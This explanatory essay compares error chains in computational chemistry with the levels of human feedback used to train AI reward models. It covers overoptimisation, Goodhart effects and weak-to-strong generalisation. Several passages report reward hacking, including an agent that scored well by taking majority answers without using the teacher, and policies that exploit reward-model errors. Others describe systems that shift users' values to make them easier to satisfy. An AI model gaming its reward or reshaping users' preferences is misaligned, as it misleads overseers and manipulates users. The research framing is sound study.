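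Participants still differed widely in their judgements after the dialogue. The method is supposed to repeat the reflection until the person confirms that their view is stable, but the studies stopped after one round to save time. They therefore did not test whether a person's views settle, and they had no later session to check whether any change lasted.

In an experiment cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) found that the order and framing of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgements. Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium argue that people who learn about such biases can correct for them, but neither expertise in the topic nor a forced pause for reflection reduced the effects in this experiment. A short pause is a weak form of reflection, however, and months of study might do more.

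Studies have found that group discussion can bring people's views closer together or push them further apart. In 2019, *America in One Room* brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. They read briefing materials, talked in mixed groups and questioned experts. James Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2021 that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many divisive proposals, compared with a control group.

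David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) instead had people discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups drawn from a single Colorado city, either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. Members of each group came to agree more with one another, but the views of people from the two cities moved further apart.

Growing agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence that its members are approaching a common target. The Colorado groups may have been more like DFT calculations with two different functionals, which converge to different limits. Mixed groups and balanced materials seem fairer, but someone still has to choose the mix, the materials and the experts, and other reasonable choices might give a different result.

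Some changes of mind do last. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that ten-minute doorstep conversations in Florida, in which canvassers encouraged voters to take the perspective of transgender people, reduced prejudice for at least three months. About a year after *America in One Room*, its participants voted differently from the control group. But a lasting change is not necessarily a move towards considered values. The canvassers wanted to change minds in one direction, and a skilful conversation with the opposite aim might have had an equally lasting effect.

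A more direct test would present the same arguments to randomly assigned groups in different orders, let them reflect for weeks, and measure whether the gap between the groups shrinks. None of these studies did this.

### Later endorsement as an experiment

Developers could also ask people later how things turned out. A user who followed an assistant's advice can say after a month whether they are glad they did. This would be the closest thing in human feedback to a laboratory measurement, because it depends on consequences that the original rater could only guess at.

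Regret is good evidence of factual mistakes. When Fred opens box A and finds it empty, he will wish he had chosen box B. Regret is weaker evidence about values, because making a choice can change what people prefer. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people, after choosing between options, came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happened most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, which is also when a developer most needs outside evidence. People also persist with failing projects because they have already invested in them, so a lack of regret may be weak evidence that they chose well.

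*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* examines a deeper form of this problem. Suppose a woman would prefer a doctor's life if she became a doctor, and a musician's life if she became a musician. If whichever life she prefers while living it is the better one, each life is better than the other, which is a contradiction. The paper resolves this by asking only how she feels about a life while she is leading it, and no longer treating her preference between two lives as decisive. But someone must then compare the strength of the doctor's satisfaction with the musician's, a kind of comparison that a reward model trained on pairwise choices avoids.

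Later verdicts identify a better option most clearly when most people would favour the same option whether they had taken A or B. The doctor and the musician, however, would each endorse her own life, and in Yudkowsky's banana example the person would be dissatisfied either way. Nobody can live through both options, so a developer would have to assign them at random and compare the groups' later verdicts.

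The test is harder still for AI systems, because they can change the values by which people later judge them. Kanwal and Tran treat preferences as variables that evolve as a person interacts with a system, so each action affects both the world and the person's standards. In simplified form, the later verdict is

V(x(a), θ(a)),

where a is what the system does, x is the outcome, and θ stands for the person's values by the time of the verdict. A developer who trains a system to increase V rewards it for better outcomes, but also for making the person easier to satisfy.

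Suppose a user values time with friends. By her present standards, she would rate a year with a practical assistant 7 out of 10 and a year with a companion chatbot 4. But a year with the companion leads her to value solitude more, and she then rates that year 9. If a year with the practical assistant would still get 7 afterwards, her later ratings favour the companion, while her original values favour the assistant. A developer can't simply side with her original values, because people sometimes have good reason to welcome the new values they acquire.

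*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and finds that each either encourages undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. Kanwal and Tran propose regulating the change itself, for instance by requiring that people endorse it on reflection and that the system does not manipulate them. But the system may also have influenced that endorsement, so the endorsement is not an independent check.

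A measurement can disturb a molecule too, and a laser pulse may break it apart. But the dissociation energy stays the same, because it is the difference between two defined states that every molecule of the same kind shares. The chemist can therefore repeat the measurement on another molecule. If a test changes a person's values, the developer has no identical copy of that person on whom to repeat it.

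### What an error bar would mean

The meaning of an error bar depends on the kind of target that considered values provide. Suppose two panels judge the same 1,000 pairs of answers, the first after reading alone and the second after group discussion, and they reach the same verdict on 800. A reward model matches the first panel on 700 pairs and the second on 780. The model therefore matches both panels on 640 pairs and neither on 160.

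If considered values are a definite target, exactly one panel is wrong on each of the 200 disputed pairs, so at least one panel has an error rate of 10% or more. If both panels are right wherever they agree, the model's true accuracy is between 64% and 84%. But the panels may share mistakes, so the real error could be larger, and these data set no upper limit on it. A third way of reflecting, with different weaknesses, might help show which panel is wrong.

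Considered values might instead be definite only within a range. In that case both ways of reflecting could be legitimate, and no further fact would settle the disputed pairs. If these two panels mark the ends of the range, the model's accuracy is anywhere from 70% to 78%. Larger panels would fix each end more precisely but would not close the gap, because it is what metrologists call definitional uncertainty. The developer could still say that the model is right on 80% of the undisputed pairs, or that a model matching both panels 85% of the time is better.

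Reflection may also leave people with conflicting values and no single target. An average accuracy of 74% would then not describe agreement with anyone's values. The developer could give an error bar only for a named group and procedure, such as the model matching the readers' conclusions 70% of the time, give or take three points. Deciding which group the system should follow would be a moral and political choice that better measurement could not settle.

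Longer studies could help distinguish these cases. If the panels' verdicts keep moving closer as reflection continues, a definite target becomes more plausible. If the gap levels off, a range fits better, and if it widens, there may be no single target. The answer probably varies with the question. Fred's choice of box has a definite answer once his wish for the diamond is fixed. On divisive political issues, the *America in One Room* and Colorado studies suggest different answers, and neither followed people long enough to show where their views would settle.

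## Using a few better labels to correct a cheaper level

Judgements that take weeks of reflection will always be scarce. Coupled-cluster energies are scarce too, and chemists use a few of them to correct many more calculations from faster methods. Developers can try the same with human feedback, where a few expert labels might correct many ordinary ones.

### Learning the difference

A chemist can model the error itself. The chemist runs the cheap method and the better one on the same small set of molecules, fits a function Δ to the difference, and adds it to the cheap result for every new molecule:

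E_high(R) ≈ E_low(R) + Δ(R),

where R describes the molecule's structure. Ramakrishnan, Rupp and colleagues (2015), in *Big Data meets Quantum Chemistry Approximations*, named this approach Δ-learning. Their correction is a weighted sum over the training molecules,

Δ(R) = Σ α_i exp(−|R − R_i|/σ).

The fit determines the weights α_i, and σ sets how quickly a training molecule's influence fades as the new molecule becomes less like it.

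They tested it on 6,095 molecules with the formula C₇H₁₀O₂. The better method was G4MP2, which combines several calculations and is widely regarded by chemists as about as accurate as experiment. The baseline, the functional B3LYP, had a mean error of 2.5 kcal/mol in the heat of atomisation. Training on 100 molecules reduced the error to 1.5 kcal/mol, training on 1,000 reduced it to 0.7, and training on 5,000 reduced it to 0.4. Models that learned the G4MP2 energies directly, without a baseline, did worse.

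Δ-learning works because the faster method already includes most of the physics, so its difference from the more accurate method usually varies less from molecule to molecule than the energy does. The regularity of the error can matter more than its size. In a test on the energies of molecules' highest occupied orbitals, a hybrid functional was off by more than 2 eV and a much cruder method by only 0.78 eV. After corrections learned from 1,000 molecules, the functional's error was below 0.1 eV and the cruder method's was 0.23 eV, because the functional's error was smooth and therefore easier to learn. *Machine Learning, Quantum Mechanics, and Chemical Compound Space* (2015) gives a related condition, that the faster and more accurate methods should rank molecules in much the same order.

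Chemists can also apply a correction where the better method is impractical. Ikeda and colleagues studied a porous sheet of linked benzene rings that repeats indefinitely. CCSD(T) is not routinely used for such structures, so they learned the difference between CCSD(T) and a very fast baseline on fragments with up to five rings, then applied it to the sheet. This assumes that the difference depends mainly on nearby atoms. On larger test molecules, the corrected energies had errors below 0.4 meV per atom, or less than 0.7 kcal/mol for a molecule of 72 atoms. That supports the assumption, but nobody had CCSD(T) energies for the sheet itself.

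### Retraining on better data

Δ-learning requires running the faster, less accurate method for every prediction. Transfer learning avoids this by training a potential on many labels from such a method and then continuing the training on a few better ones.

The best-known early example is ANI-1ccx. Smith, Nebgen and colleagues (2019) trained it on DFT energies for 5 million structures, then on coupled-cluster energies for about 500,000 of them (*Approaching coupled cluster accuracy with a general-purpose neural network potential*). *The interlocking process in molecular machines explained by a combined approach* reports that they adjusted only two of the network's layers in the second stage and kept two fixed, to avoid overfitting the smaller dataset. The table gives average errors in kcal/mol.

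| Method | Different shapes of one molecule | Hydrocarbon reactions | Isomerisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DFT method behind the first labels | 1.42 | 16.4 | 3.8 |
| Potential trained on DFT only | 1.97 | 19.1 | 4.6 |
| ANI-1ccx | 1.46 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The potential trained only on DFT had the errors of DFT plus some of its own. After retraining on coupled-cluster data, it was far more accurate than DFT on reactions. Much of the DFT error on the hydrocarbon reactions probably came from a modest basis set, so retraining had a systematic error to correct. Training on DFT first also helped, as shown by the error of 1.81 on the first test for a potential trained only on the coupled-cluster data. Retraining also improved the forces, although the coupled-cluster data contained only energies.

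A retrained potential has no physical baseline to keep its predictions reasonable for unfamiliar structures. Allen and colleagues used theirs to model the conversion of hydrogen cyanide (HCN) to its isomer HNC. It predicted the product's energy to within about 0.6 kcal/mol of the coupled-cluster value, but its barrier was almost 11 kcal/mol too high. Chemists can combine the two approaches to limit this risk. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced quantum chemical method with broad applicability* describes AIQM1, a 2021 method that keeps a fast quantum baseline and trains the correction in two steps, first towards DFT and then towards coupled cluster.

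### Predicting a method that supplied no labels

Both approaches train the potential to match the best method used for its labels. In October 2026 Dral and colleagues showed that a potential can be more accurate than every method it learned from.

Their first example is ammonia, whose three hydrogen atoms can flip from one side of the nitrogen to the other. They trained one network on Hartree–Fock, CCSD, CCSD(T) and MP2, a less computationally demanding estimate of how electrons avoid one another. They used each method with two basis sets, and an extra input specified which of the eight combinations to predict. All 4,827 training structures had labels from the least demanding combinations, but only 30% had labels from the most demanding one.

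After training, they put the network's predictions into a formula that chemists already used for real calculations:

E ≈ E_HF(∞) + E_MP2,corr(∞) + [E_CCSD(T) − E_MP2](small basis).

The symbol ∞ marks a value extrapolated to an infinite basis set, and "corr" is the part of the MP2 energy not included in the Hartree–Fock energy. The formula assumes that the difference between CCSD(T) and MP2 hardly changes with the basis set.

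On 297 new structures, the extrapolated predictions had a mean error of 0.017 kcal/mol, compared with 0.085 for the best training method, CCSD(T) with the larger basis set. Applying the same extrapolation formula to real calculations gave an error of 0.010, so the network kept most of the improvement.

The reference values were themselves CCSD(T) energies, extrapolated from still larger basis sets. The improvement therefore reduces basis-set error but leaves any error in the treatment of triple excitations. A second test used the reaction of a hydrogen atom with H₂, which is small enough for full configuration interaction and has a known exact barrier of 9.609 kcal/mol. Two versions of the extrapolation gave 9.54 and 9.61, while the best training method gave 9.79.

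The network still needed suitable structures to learn from, and few of those for ammonia had the hydrogen atoms close together. At an angle of 86° between two N–H bonds, the extrapolated prediction was off by 0.134 kcal/mol and the best training method by 0.104. At 78°, the network's error reached 0.52. The same extrapolation formula applied to real calculations was off by at most 0.016, so the error came from the network's predictions.

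The other main example is malonaldehyde, in which a proton moves from one oxygen atom to another. Here the methods were hybrid functionals that differ only in the fraction *a* of Hartree–Fock exchange:

E_xc(a) = a E_x(HF) + (1 − a) E_x(B88) + E_c(LYP).

B88 is a standard approximation to exchange, and LYP is a standard approximation to the remaining interaction between electrons. Dral and colleagues trained a network on the functionals with *a* = 0, 0.25 and 1, and it could then predict energies for any value in between. It matched two functionals left out of training to within about 0.01 kcal/mol.

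They then computed CCSD(T) energies for the starting structure and the top of the barrier, and chose *a* = 0.455 so that the network's barrier matched the CCSD(T) one. The barrier between the network's own lowest and highest points on the path was off by 0.05 kcal/mol, compared with 1.23 for the best training functional.

As they point out, they had chosen *a* to match the barrier, so this is not an independent test. At other points along the path, the error was 0.14 kcal/mol, compared with 0.46 to 0.84 for the training functionals. On 132 held-out structures slightly off the path, the network's error was 0.43 and the best training functional's was 0.51, a difference that could be due to chance. A real DFT calculation with *a* = 0.455 also had an error of 0.43, so a better network would not have reduced the errors that remained after they fitted *a* to the barrier.

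Both examples depend on chemists already knowing how the methods are related. For ammonia, theory predicts roughly how the error shrinks as the basis set grows. For malonaldehyde, the functionals differ in one known ingredient, and the energy changes smoothly with it. Dral and colleagues worked with one small system at a time and say it is still an open question whether a general-purpose potential can learn such relations well enough.

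A developer could try to extrapolate human judgement in the same way. Suppose 40% of people prefer answer B after 5 minutes, 52% after 20 minutes and 58% after 80 minutes. The second increase is half the first, and if the increases keep halving, the share will approach 64%. But no theory of reflection predicts that they will. After a few more hours, people might come across an argument that lowers the share to 45%.

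### Correcting ordinary raters with experts

The classic statistical method for correcting rater errors doesn't require better labels. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces it to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 estimated the true labels and each rater's error rate together. Their procedure can start from the majority label for each item. It estimates how often each rater departs from these labels, re-estimates the labels with more weight on reliable raters, and repeats until the labels stop changing. With two equally common options, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), so one rater who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time.

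This can backfire when raters share a mistake. If most of them trust a confident tone, the procedure will treat the few who don't as unreliable and give their labels less weight. The developer then needs labels from someone outside the group.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of such labels to correct an average. They designed it for the predictions of machine learning models, but crowd ratings can take the place of the predictions:

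corrected average = (crowd average on a large set) + (average of expert minus crowd on a checked set).

Suppose crowd raters accept 71% of 10,000 answers. Experts and crowd raters both judge another 400 answers, drawn at random from the same source. The crowd accepts 70% of these and the experts accept 62%, so the corrected estimate of the expert acceptance rate is 71 − 8 = 63%. If the two groups disagree on 12% of the checked answers, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. The 400 expert labels alone would give a standard error of 2.4 points, and the developer would need almost 800 of them to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

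The benefit disappears if the groups disagree on more than about a quarter of the answers, because the difference then varies more than the experts' labels do. Δ-learning has much the same condition. The experts must also check a random sample of the answers. If they see only answers that someone has complained about, their correction will be wrong for the rest.

The better label here is an expert's, so the method removes bias relative to experts, including any mistakes they share. It also corrects only an average, whereas a reward model needs a correction for each answer. A developer could copy Δ-learning more closely and fit

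r_expert(x, y) ≈ r_crowd(x, y) + δ(x, y)

to a few hundred expert comparisons, where x is the prompt and y the answer. The result would depend on why the experts differ from the crowd. If they mainly give less credit for length, the correction depends on one feature, and a few hundred comparisons could determine its size. If they differ because they look up the citations, two answers that read almost alike may need opposite corrections. A small sample of expert labels would not teach the reward model which other citations are false.

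The same kind of label may count as better in one project and as cheap in another. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reweights noisy comparisons to suit a small target set, with ordinary raters as the reference level. One target set is called "Expert" because its prompts are difficult, but its labels are ordinary votes from the website Arena. Some of the cheap labels came from a language model, which agreed with human votes 68% of the time.

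### Strong students of weak teachers

A model may also correct some of its teacher's mistakes without seeing any better labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models that are now long out of date. They trained a small model on correct labels and let it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a larger model on the small model's labels. They measured the *performance gap recovered*,

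PGR = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score of the larger model when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues changed the training to encourage confident predictions, which made it easier for GPT-4 to disagree with its teacher. The results for reward modelling were much worse, and no method worked in every setting.

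The student can do better than its teacher because it learned a great deal from text before this training, and the labels mostly show it which of its abilities to use. A potential trained from scratch has only its labels, although it can average out irregular noise in them.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them.

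If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The simplest proofs of this kind assume that the student can represent the true answers and that it chooses the closest match to the teacher's labels that it can represent. The guaranteed gain is zero if the student can copy the teacher perfectly. A teacher's habit of favouring long answers is easy to copy, so the student may well inherit it. Burns and colleagues have a similar worry that human mistakes could be easier to imitate than those of a small model, because future models will probably understand well how people err.

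The better labels in this experiment were an answer key for the language tasks and chess puzzles. For reward modelling they came from OpenAI's preference data for ChatGPT, so a label was "correct" if it matched a rater's choice. The researchers used these labels to train the teacher, set the ceiling and score the student, but did not train the student on them. While improving their methods, they checked scores against these labels many times, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks.

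In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

The better labels were again an answer key, made from existing preference datasets. The agents couldn't see it, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and got a score each time. A developer with only weak labels would have no such score to guide the search. On the mathematics tasks, an agent also found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, which let it score well without using the teacher.

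One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78% of the gap, resembles Dawid and Skene's procedure. It estimates how the teacher's error rate varies from example to example and combines each label with the student's own prediction. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with production data, the improvement was half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels, though the researchers suspect they had not found the right way to elicit them.

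### Which levels a correction can reach

Δ-learning and transfer learning need samples from their target level. Experts can provide these, so a correction may bring a reward model closer to expert judgement. But expert labels can be much noisier than coupled-cluster energies. Assuming all pairs were equally hard, each safety researcher in Baig, Joren and Benton's study was right only about 62% of the time before discussion. At that accuracy, a majority vote would need about 27 independent experts to be right on 90% of pairs. A correction with one or two features would need fewer labels per pair, because the fit combines information from all the pairs.

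Nobody can collect considered values directly. A developer could pay 200 people to spend a week on a set of difficult questions, with access to sources and opposing arguments, and then use their conclusions to fit a correction to the reward model. This would bring the model closer to considered values only if those conclusions are at least imperfect samples of them. Testing on held-out conclusions could show how well the model predicts what people think after a week, but not whether the week of thought improved their judgement.

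CCSD(T) also only approximates the exact energy, but chemists can check it on systems such as hydrogen plus H₂, where they know the exact barrier. The closest equivalent in human feedback is a question that depends on facts, such as which box holds Fred's diamond. Almost anyone would accept the choice Fred makes after seeing inside both boxes as evidence of what he wanted, so a correction for factual mistakes like this can recover what he wanted.

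The user who came to prefer solitude after a year with a companion chatbot is a harder case. Her verdicts from before and after that year are both available, and either could serve as the better label. A developer could fit an accurate correction towards either, but the two corrections would move the reward model in opposite directions.

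## How errors add up and what optimisation does to them

Correcting one link still leaves errors at the others, and the user of a chain is affected by their total. For energies the total is a sum:

E_potential − E_exact = (E_potential − E_DFT) + (E_DFT − E_CCSD(T)) + (E_CCSD(T) − E_exact).

Suppose, for illustration, that the three differences on the right have sizes of 1, 3 and 0.5 kcal/mol. If they all have the same sign, the total error is 4.5 kcal/mol. If the two smaller ones have the opposite sign to the largest, the total is 1.5 kcal/mol. If the three are typical sizes of independent errors that average zero, their squares add, and the typical total is √(1² + 3² + 0.5²), about 3.2 kcal/mol.

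The link with the largest error dominates such a sum. A perfect potential would reduce the total error only from 3.2 to 3.0, whereas halving the DFT error would reduce it to 1.9.

Agreement rates combine differently, because two errors in a two-way choice cancel. For example, a reward model might match raters on 75% of pairs, and raters might match their own considered judgement on 80%, though nobody has measured the second figure. The model picks the considered answer when both matches hold or both fail. If the failures are independent, that happens on 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65% of pairs.

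If the errors are not independent, the model could be right on anywhere from 55% to 95% of pairs. At the low end, it copies every mistake the raters make and adds its own elsewhere. At the high end, it departs from the raters on every pair they get wrong and on another 5% of all pairs. With the same two measured rates, a model that reproduces nine in ten of the raters' mistakes would be right 59% of the time, while one that avoids three quarters of them, perhaps because they were careless errors that average out in training, would be right 85% of the time.

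For a longer chain of independent links with agreement rates p₁, p₂ and so on, the overall rate is

½ + ½(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)…

A third link at 90% would lower the 65% to 62%. Chemists can often avoid this accumulation of error by comparing a potential directly with experiment on small molecules, but developers can make such a direct check only on questions with known answers.

### Why the best-scoring candidate disappoints

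These totals describe typical candidates, but chemists and developers mostly use a chain to pick the best ones. Candidates with errors in their favour are more likely to rank first, so the top candidate's error is usually worse than average.

Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality V plus an error X, where V and X are independent and standard normal, so the average error is zero. The table shows the effect of picking the candidate with the highest score.

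| Candidates | Expected score of the winner | Its expected true quality | Expected quality of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

When true quality and error have equal variance, half of the winner's expected gain in score is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal distributions. If V is true quality and X is error, quality makes up a fraction Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) of the expected gain. If the error's standard deviation were twice that of quality, the fraction would be one fifth. Quality would still rise with every increase in the number of candidates, so selection would be disappointing but not harmful.

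The result changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error follows a Cauchy distribution, a standard example, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected true quality of only about 0.06. Extreme errors are common enough that a huge score almost always comes from a huge error, and the candidate's true quality is ordinary.

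*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this more generally for errors that are independent of quality. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, raising the required score eventually yields candidates no better than a random one. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, true quality rises without limit. The average error can be the same in both cases, so a developer who knows only the average cannot tell which applies.

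Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of random text and of a chatbot's answers mostly looked light-tailed, and a search for text with extreme scores found nothing high enough to matter. This is mildly reassuring, but both models are small and old. They also think that real errors probably depend on quality. If so, the favourable theorem does not apply.

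### An early experiment on overoptimisation

In 2022 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how true quality changes as a developer optimises for a learned score. Human labels at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. Later researchers still use this set-up, although the original models are long out of date.

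They then optimised against the proxy using reinforcement learning and *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

To compare different amounts of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised and the original distribution of answers:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

P(x) is the probability of answer x after optimisation, and Q(x) is its probability before. The KL divergence is zero if no probabilities have changed. If the model now gives only a tenth of its former answers, each ten times as often, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for n = 100.

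With d = √KL, the gold score followed these curves:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. α gives the initial gain from optimisation, and β determines how quickly that gain turns into a loss. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Beyond that, picking from more answers lowers the chosen answer's gold-model score, although its proxy score keeps rising.

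Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and more training data also helped. But proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Independent, normally distributed error only slows the improvement in the gold score, so it cannot explain why the score falls. Gao and colleagues think the score fell mainly because optimisation pushed answers outside the range covered by the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving them higher scores well after the extra length has stopped helping.

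The gold model was a stand-in for people, so the experiment measured the error of one reward model against another, much as a test against DFT measures only the error in the lowest link of the chemistry chain. Gao and colleagues say that optimisation can also exploit the gap between people's labels and what they want, and that their set-up does not capture this. Their gold labels had no noise, and the two kinds of model may have shared some errors.

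*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the answers, so the judge was again a model rather than a person.

### Accurate models that give bad results

Developers often penalise KL divergence to keep a language model close to its original behaviour, where they trust the reward model more. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

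Heavy-tailed errors can make such a penalty useless. Suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t², and the model changes so that one answer in 100 has an error above 1,000. The average reward rises by about ten points or more, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08, because 99% of the answers still come from almost the same distribution. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a penalty based on the Rényi divergence prevents such unlimited inflation for a broad class of tails, because it limits how much more likely the answers with extreme rewards can become.

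A reward model can also fail without heavy tails, if its errors are on answers that its test data rarely cover. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies the *regret* of a trained policy, which is how far its true reward falls short of the best achievable. The paper proves that a low enough test error guarantees low regret if the data cover every possible answer, but the rarer the rarest answers are, the lower the error must be. For any fixed test error, there are realistic datasets on which a reward model achieves that error but the policy that maximises the model's score has high regret.

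In a post with the same title, Lukas Fluri gives the example of harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. If one training answer in a million looks like this and the reward model overrates such answers by ten points, its average error rises by only 0.00001 points. But a policy that maximises the score may give such an answer every time. Collecting more data of the same kind hardly helps, because harmful answers can take a huge number of forms and some will always be rare.

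The theorem also covers training with a KL penalty. If the original model gives an answer once in a billion tries, a model that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of about 21 from the original. At 0.1 points per unit of divergence, the penalty is 2.1 points, so an answer overrated by ten points could still win.

These proofs cover worst cases. They show that a bad reward model can pass the test, but not how often ordinary training produces one. They also concern the policy that scores highest under the learned reward, which training may never find.

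*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, April 2026) instead analyses how the model changes during training. It proves, for a simplified language model with one prompt, that errors on answers the original model rarely gives have almost no effect over a limited period of training. Fluri's emoji answers might therefore do no harm in practice. But the guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues, so a model trained for a long time could still learn to give them.

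Some errors in a reward model can help training. In one of Shang and colleagues' examples, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the original model gives the mediocre answer much more often than the best one, training with the correct rewards makes the mediocre answer dominant and then stalls. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 prevents this, so training reaches the best answer sooner.

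A similar effect appeared when a small language model was trained to follow two instructions at once. If the model already followed one far more often than the other, giving it half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, whereas giving it credit only for following both could teach it both.

A reward model's accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to the results of training with it. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and tried several versions of accuracy, including some that ignore errors likely to be harmless. These versions usually predicted the results better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. The true reward in these tests again came from another reward model.

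Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) avoided that weakness in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* by using mathematics problems with known answers. They tested 14 reward models by using each one to pick the best of up to 1,024 solutions, and measured how far its scores diverged from correctness. They then checked which benchmark designs predicted this divergence, using r², the share of its variation that a benchmark accounts for.

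A design from an established benchmark compares one human solution with one from a version of GPT-4 without feedback training. Its r² was only 0.01 to 0.03. One problem was that the human solutions were much shorter than typical machine-written ones, so length and style could affect the scores. The best design used three correct and three incorrect solutions from various models and had an r² of 0.84 to 0.94.

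The link between accuracy and results is therefore weak partly because the tests are flawed, and better tests can strengthen it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found that how accuracy is measured considerably affects how well it predicts results. But for questions without an answer key, nobody can yet check whether test designs like Kim's predict the result that people would endorse.

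### Searches that exploit errors in chemistry

Chemists face the same problem when they search for new materials. A crystal is thermodynamically stable if no combination of competing compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Its *energy above the hull* is the amount by which its energy exceeds that of the lowest-energy combination, or zero if the crystal is stable. A search for low values tends to pick crystals whose energies the calculation underestimates.

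An, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis*, rechecked 894 crystals that an earlier automated search using the functional PBE had reported as stable. They first removed duplicates, materials already in a standard database, and compounds of rare-earth elements, for which DFT is often unreliable. They then applied three tests.

| Test | Method | Crystals tested | Crystals that passed |
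|---|---|---|---|
| Stable against a fuller list of competitors | PBE | 603 | 298 (49%) |
| Holds its structure when the atoms vibrate | Machine-learned potential | 298 | 166 (56%) |
| Stable according to a better functional | SCAN | 166 | 109 (66%) |

The first test removed the most crystals, although it used the same functional as the original search. VBr₅, for example, had looked stable because the earlier comparison left out some other compounds of vanadium and bromine, not because its own energy was wrong. When An and colleagues added those compounds, VBr₅ was 29 meV per atom above the hull.

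The last test measures the effect of moving up one rung of Jacob's ladder, from PBE to SCAN, and about a third of the remaining crystals failed it. For example, PBE had predicted that NiCl₃ was stable, but SCAN put it 109 meV per atom above the hull, and experiments have found only NiCl₂ to be stable. SCAN's formation energies have about half the error of PBE's, but SCAN is still an approximation, so some of the 109 crystals that passed may also be unstable. The vibration test is less certain because it relied on a potential, which is a lower level of the chain than DFT.

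Survival rates depend heavily on what counts as success. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) reports that 99% of the candidates from its search were within 100 meV per atom of stability in DFT. VBr₅ would easily meet that threshold, but An and colleagues required less than 1 meV.

Recheck results also depend on how candidates are chosen for rechecking. *Navigating Sparse Singlet Fission Chemical Space* (2026) used a learned model to find molecules that might improve solar cells, then rechecked a random 1% (275,582 molecules) of those that passed its filters. In a DFT-based calculation, 90.8% of the sample also met the energy criteria. A random sample largely avoids the winner's error, so this result does not show how well the highest-ranked molecules would have done.

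Crystals with unfamiliar structures tend to fail DFT checks more often. In *Site-orbit masked twin-branch Transformer for symmetry-constrained crystal generation*, from November 2026, researchers used a learned model to choose two shortlists of 70 generated crystals. DFT calculations showed that 16 crystals were stable on the shortlist with known structural patterns, but only five on the one with unknown patterns.

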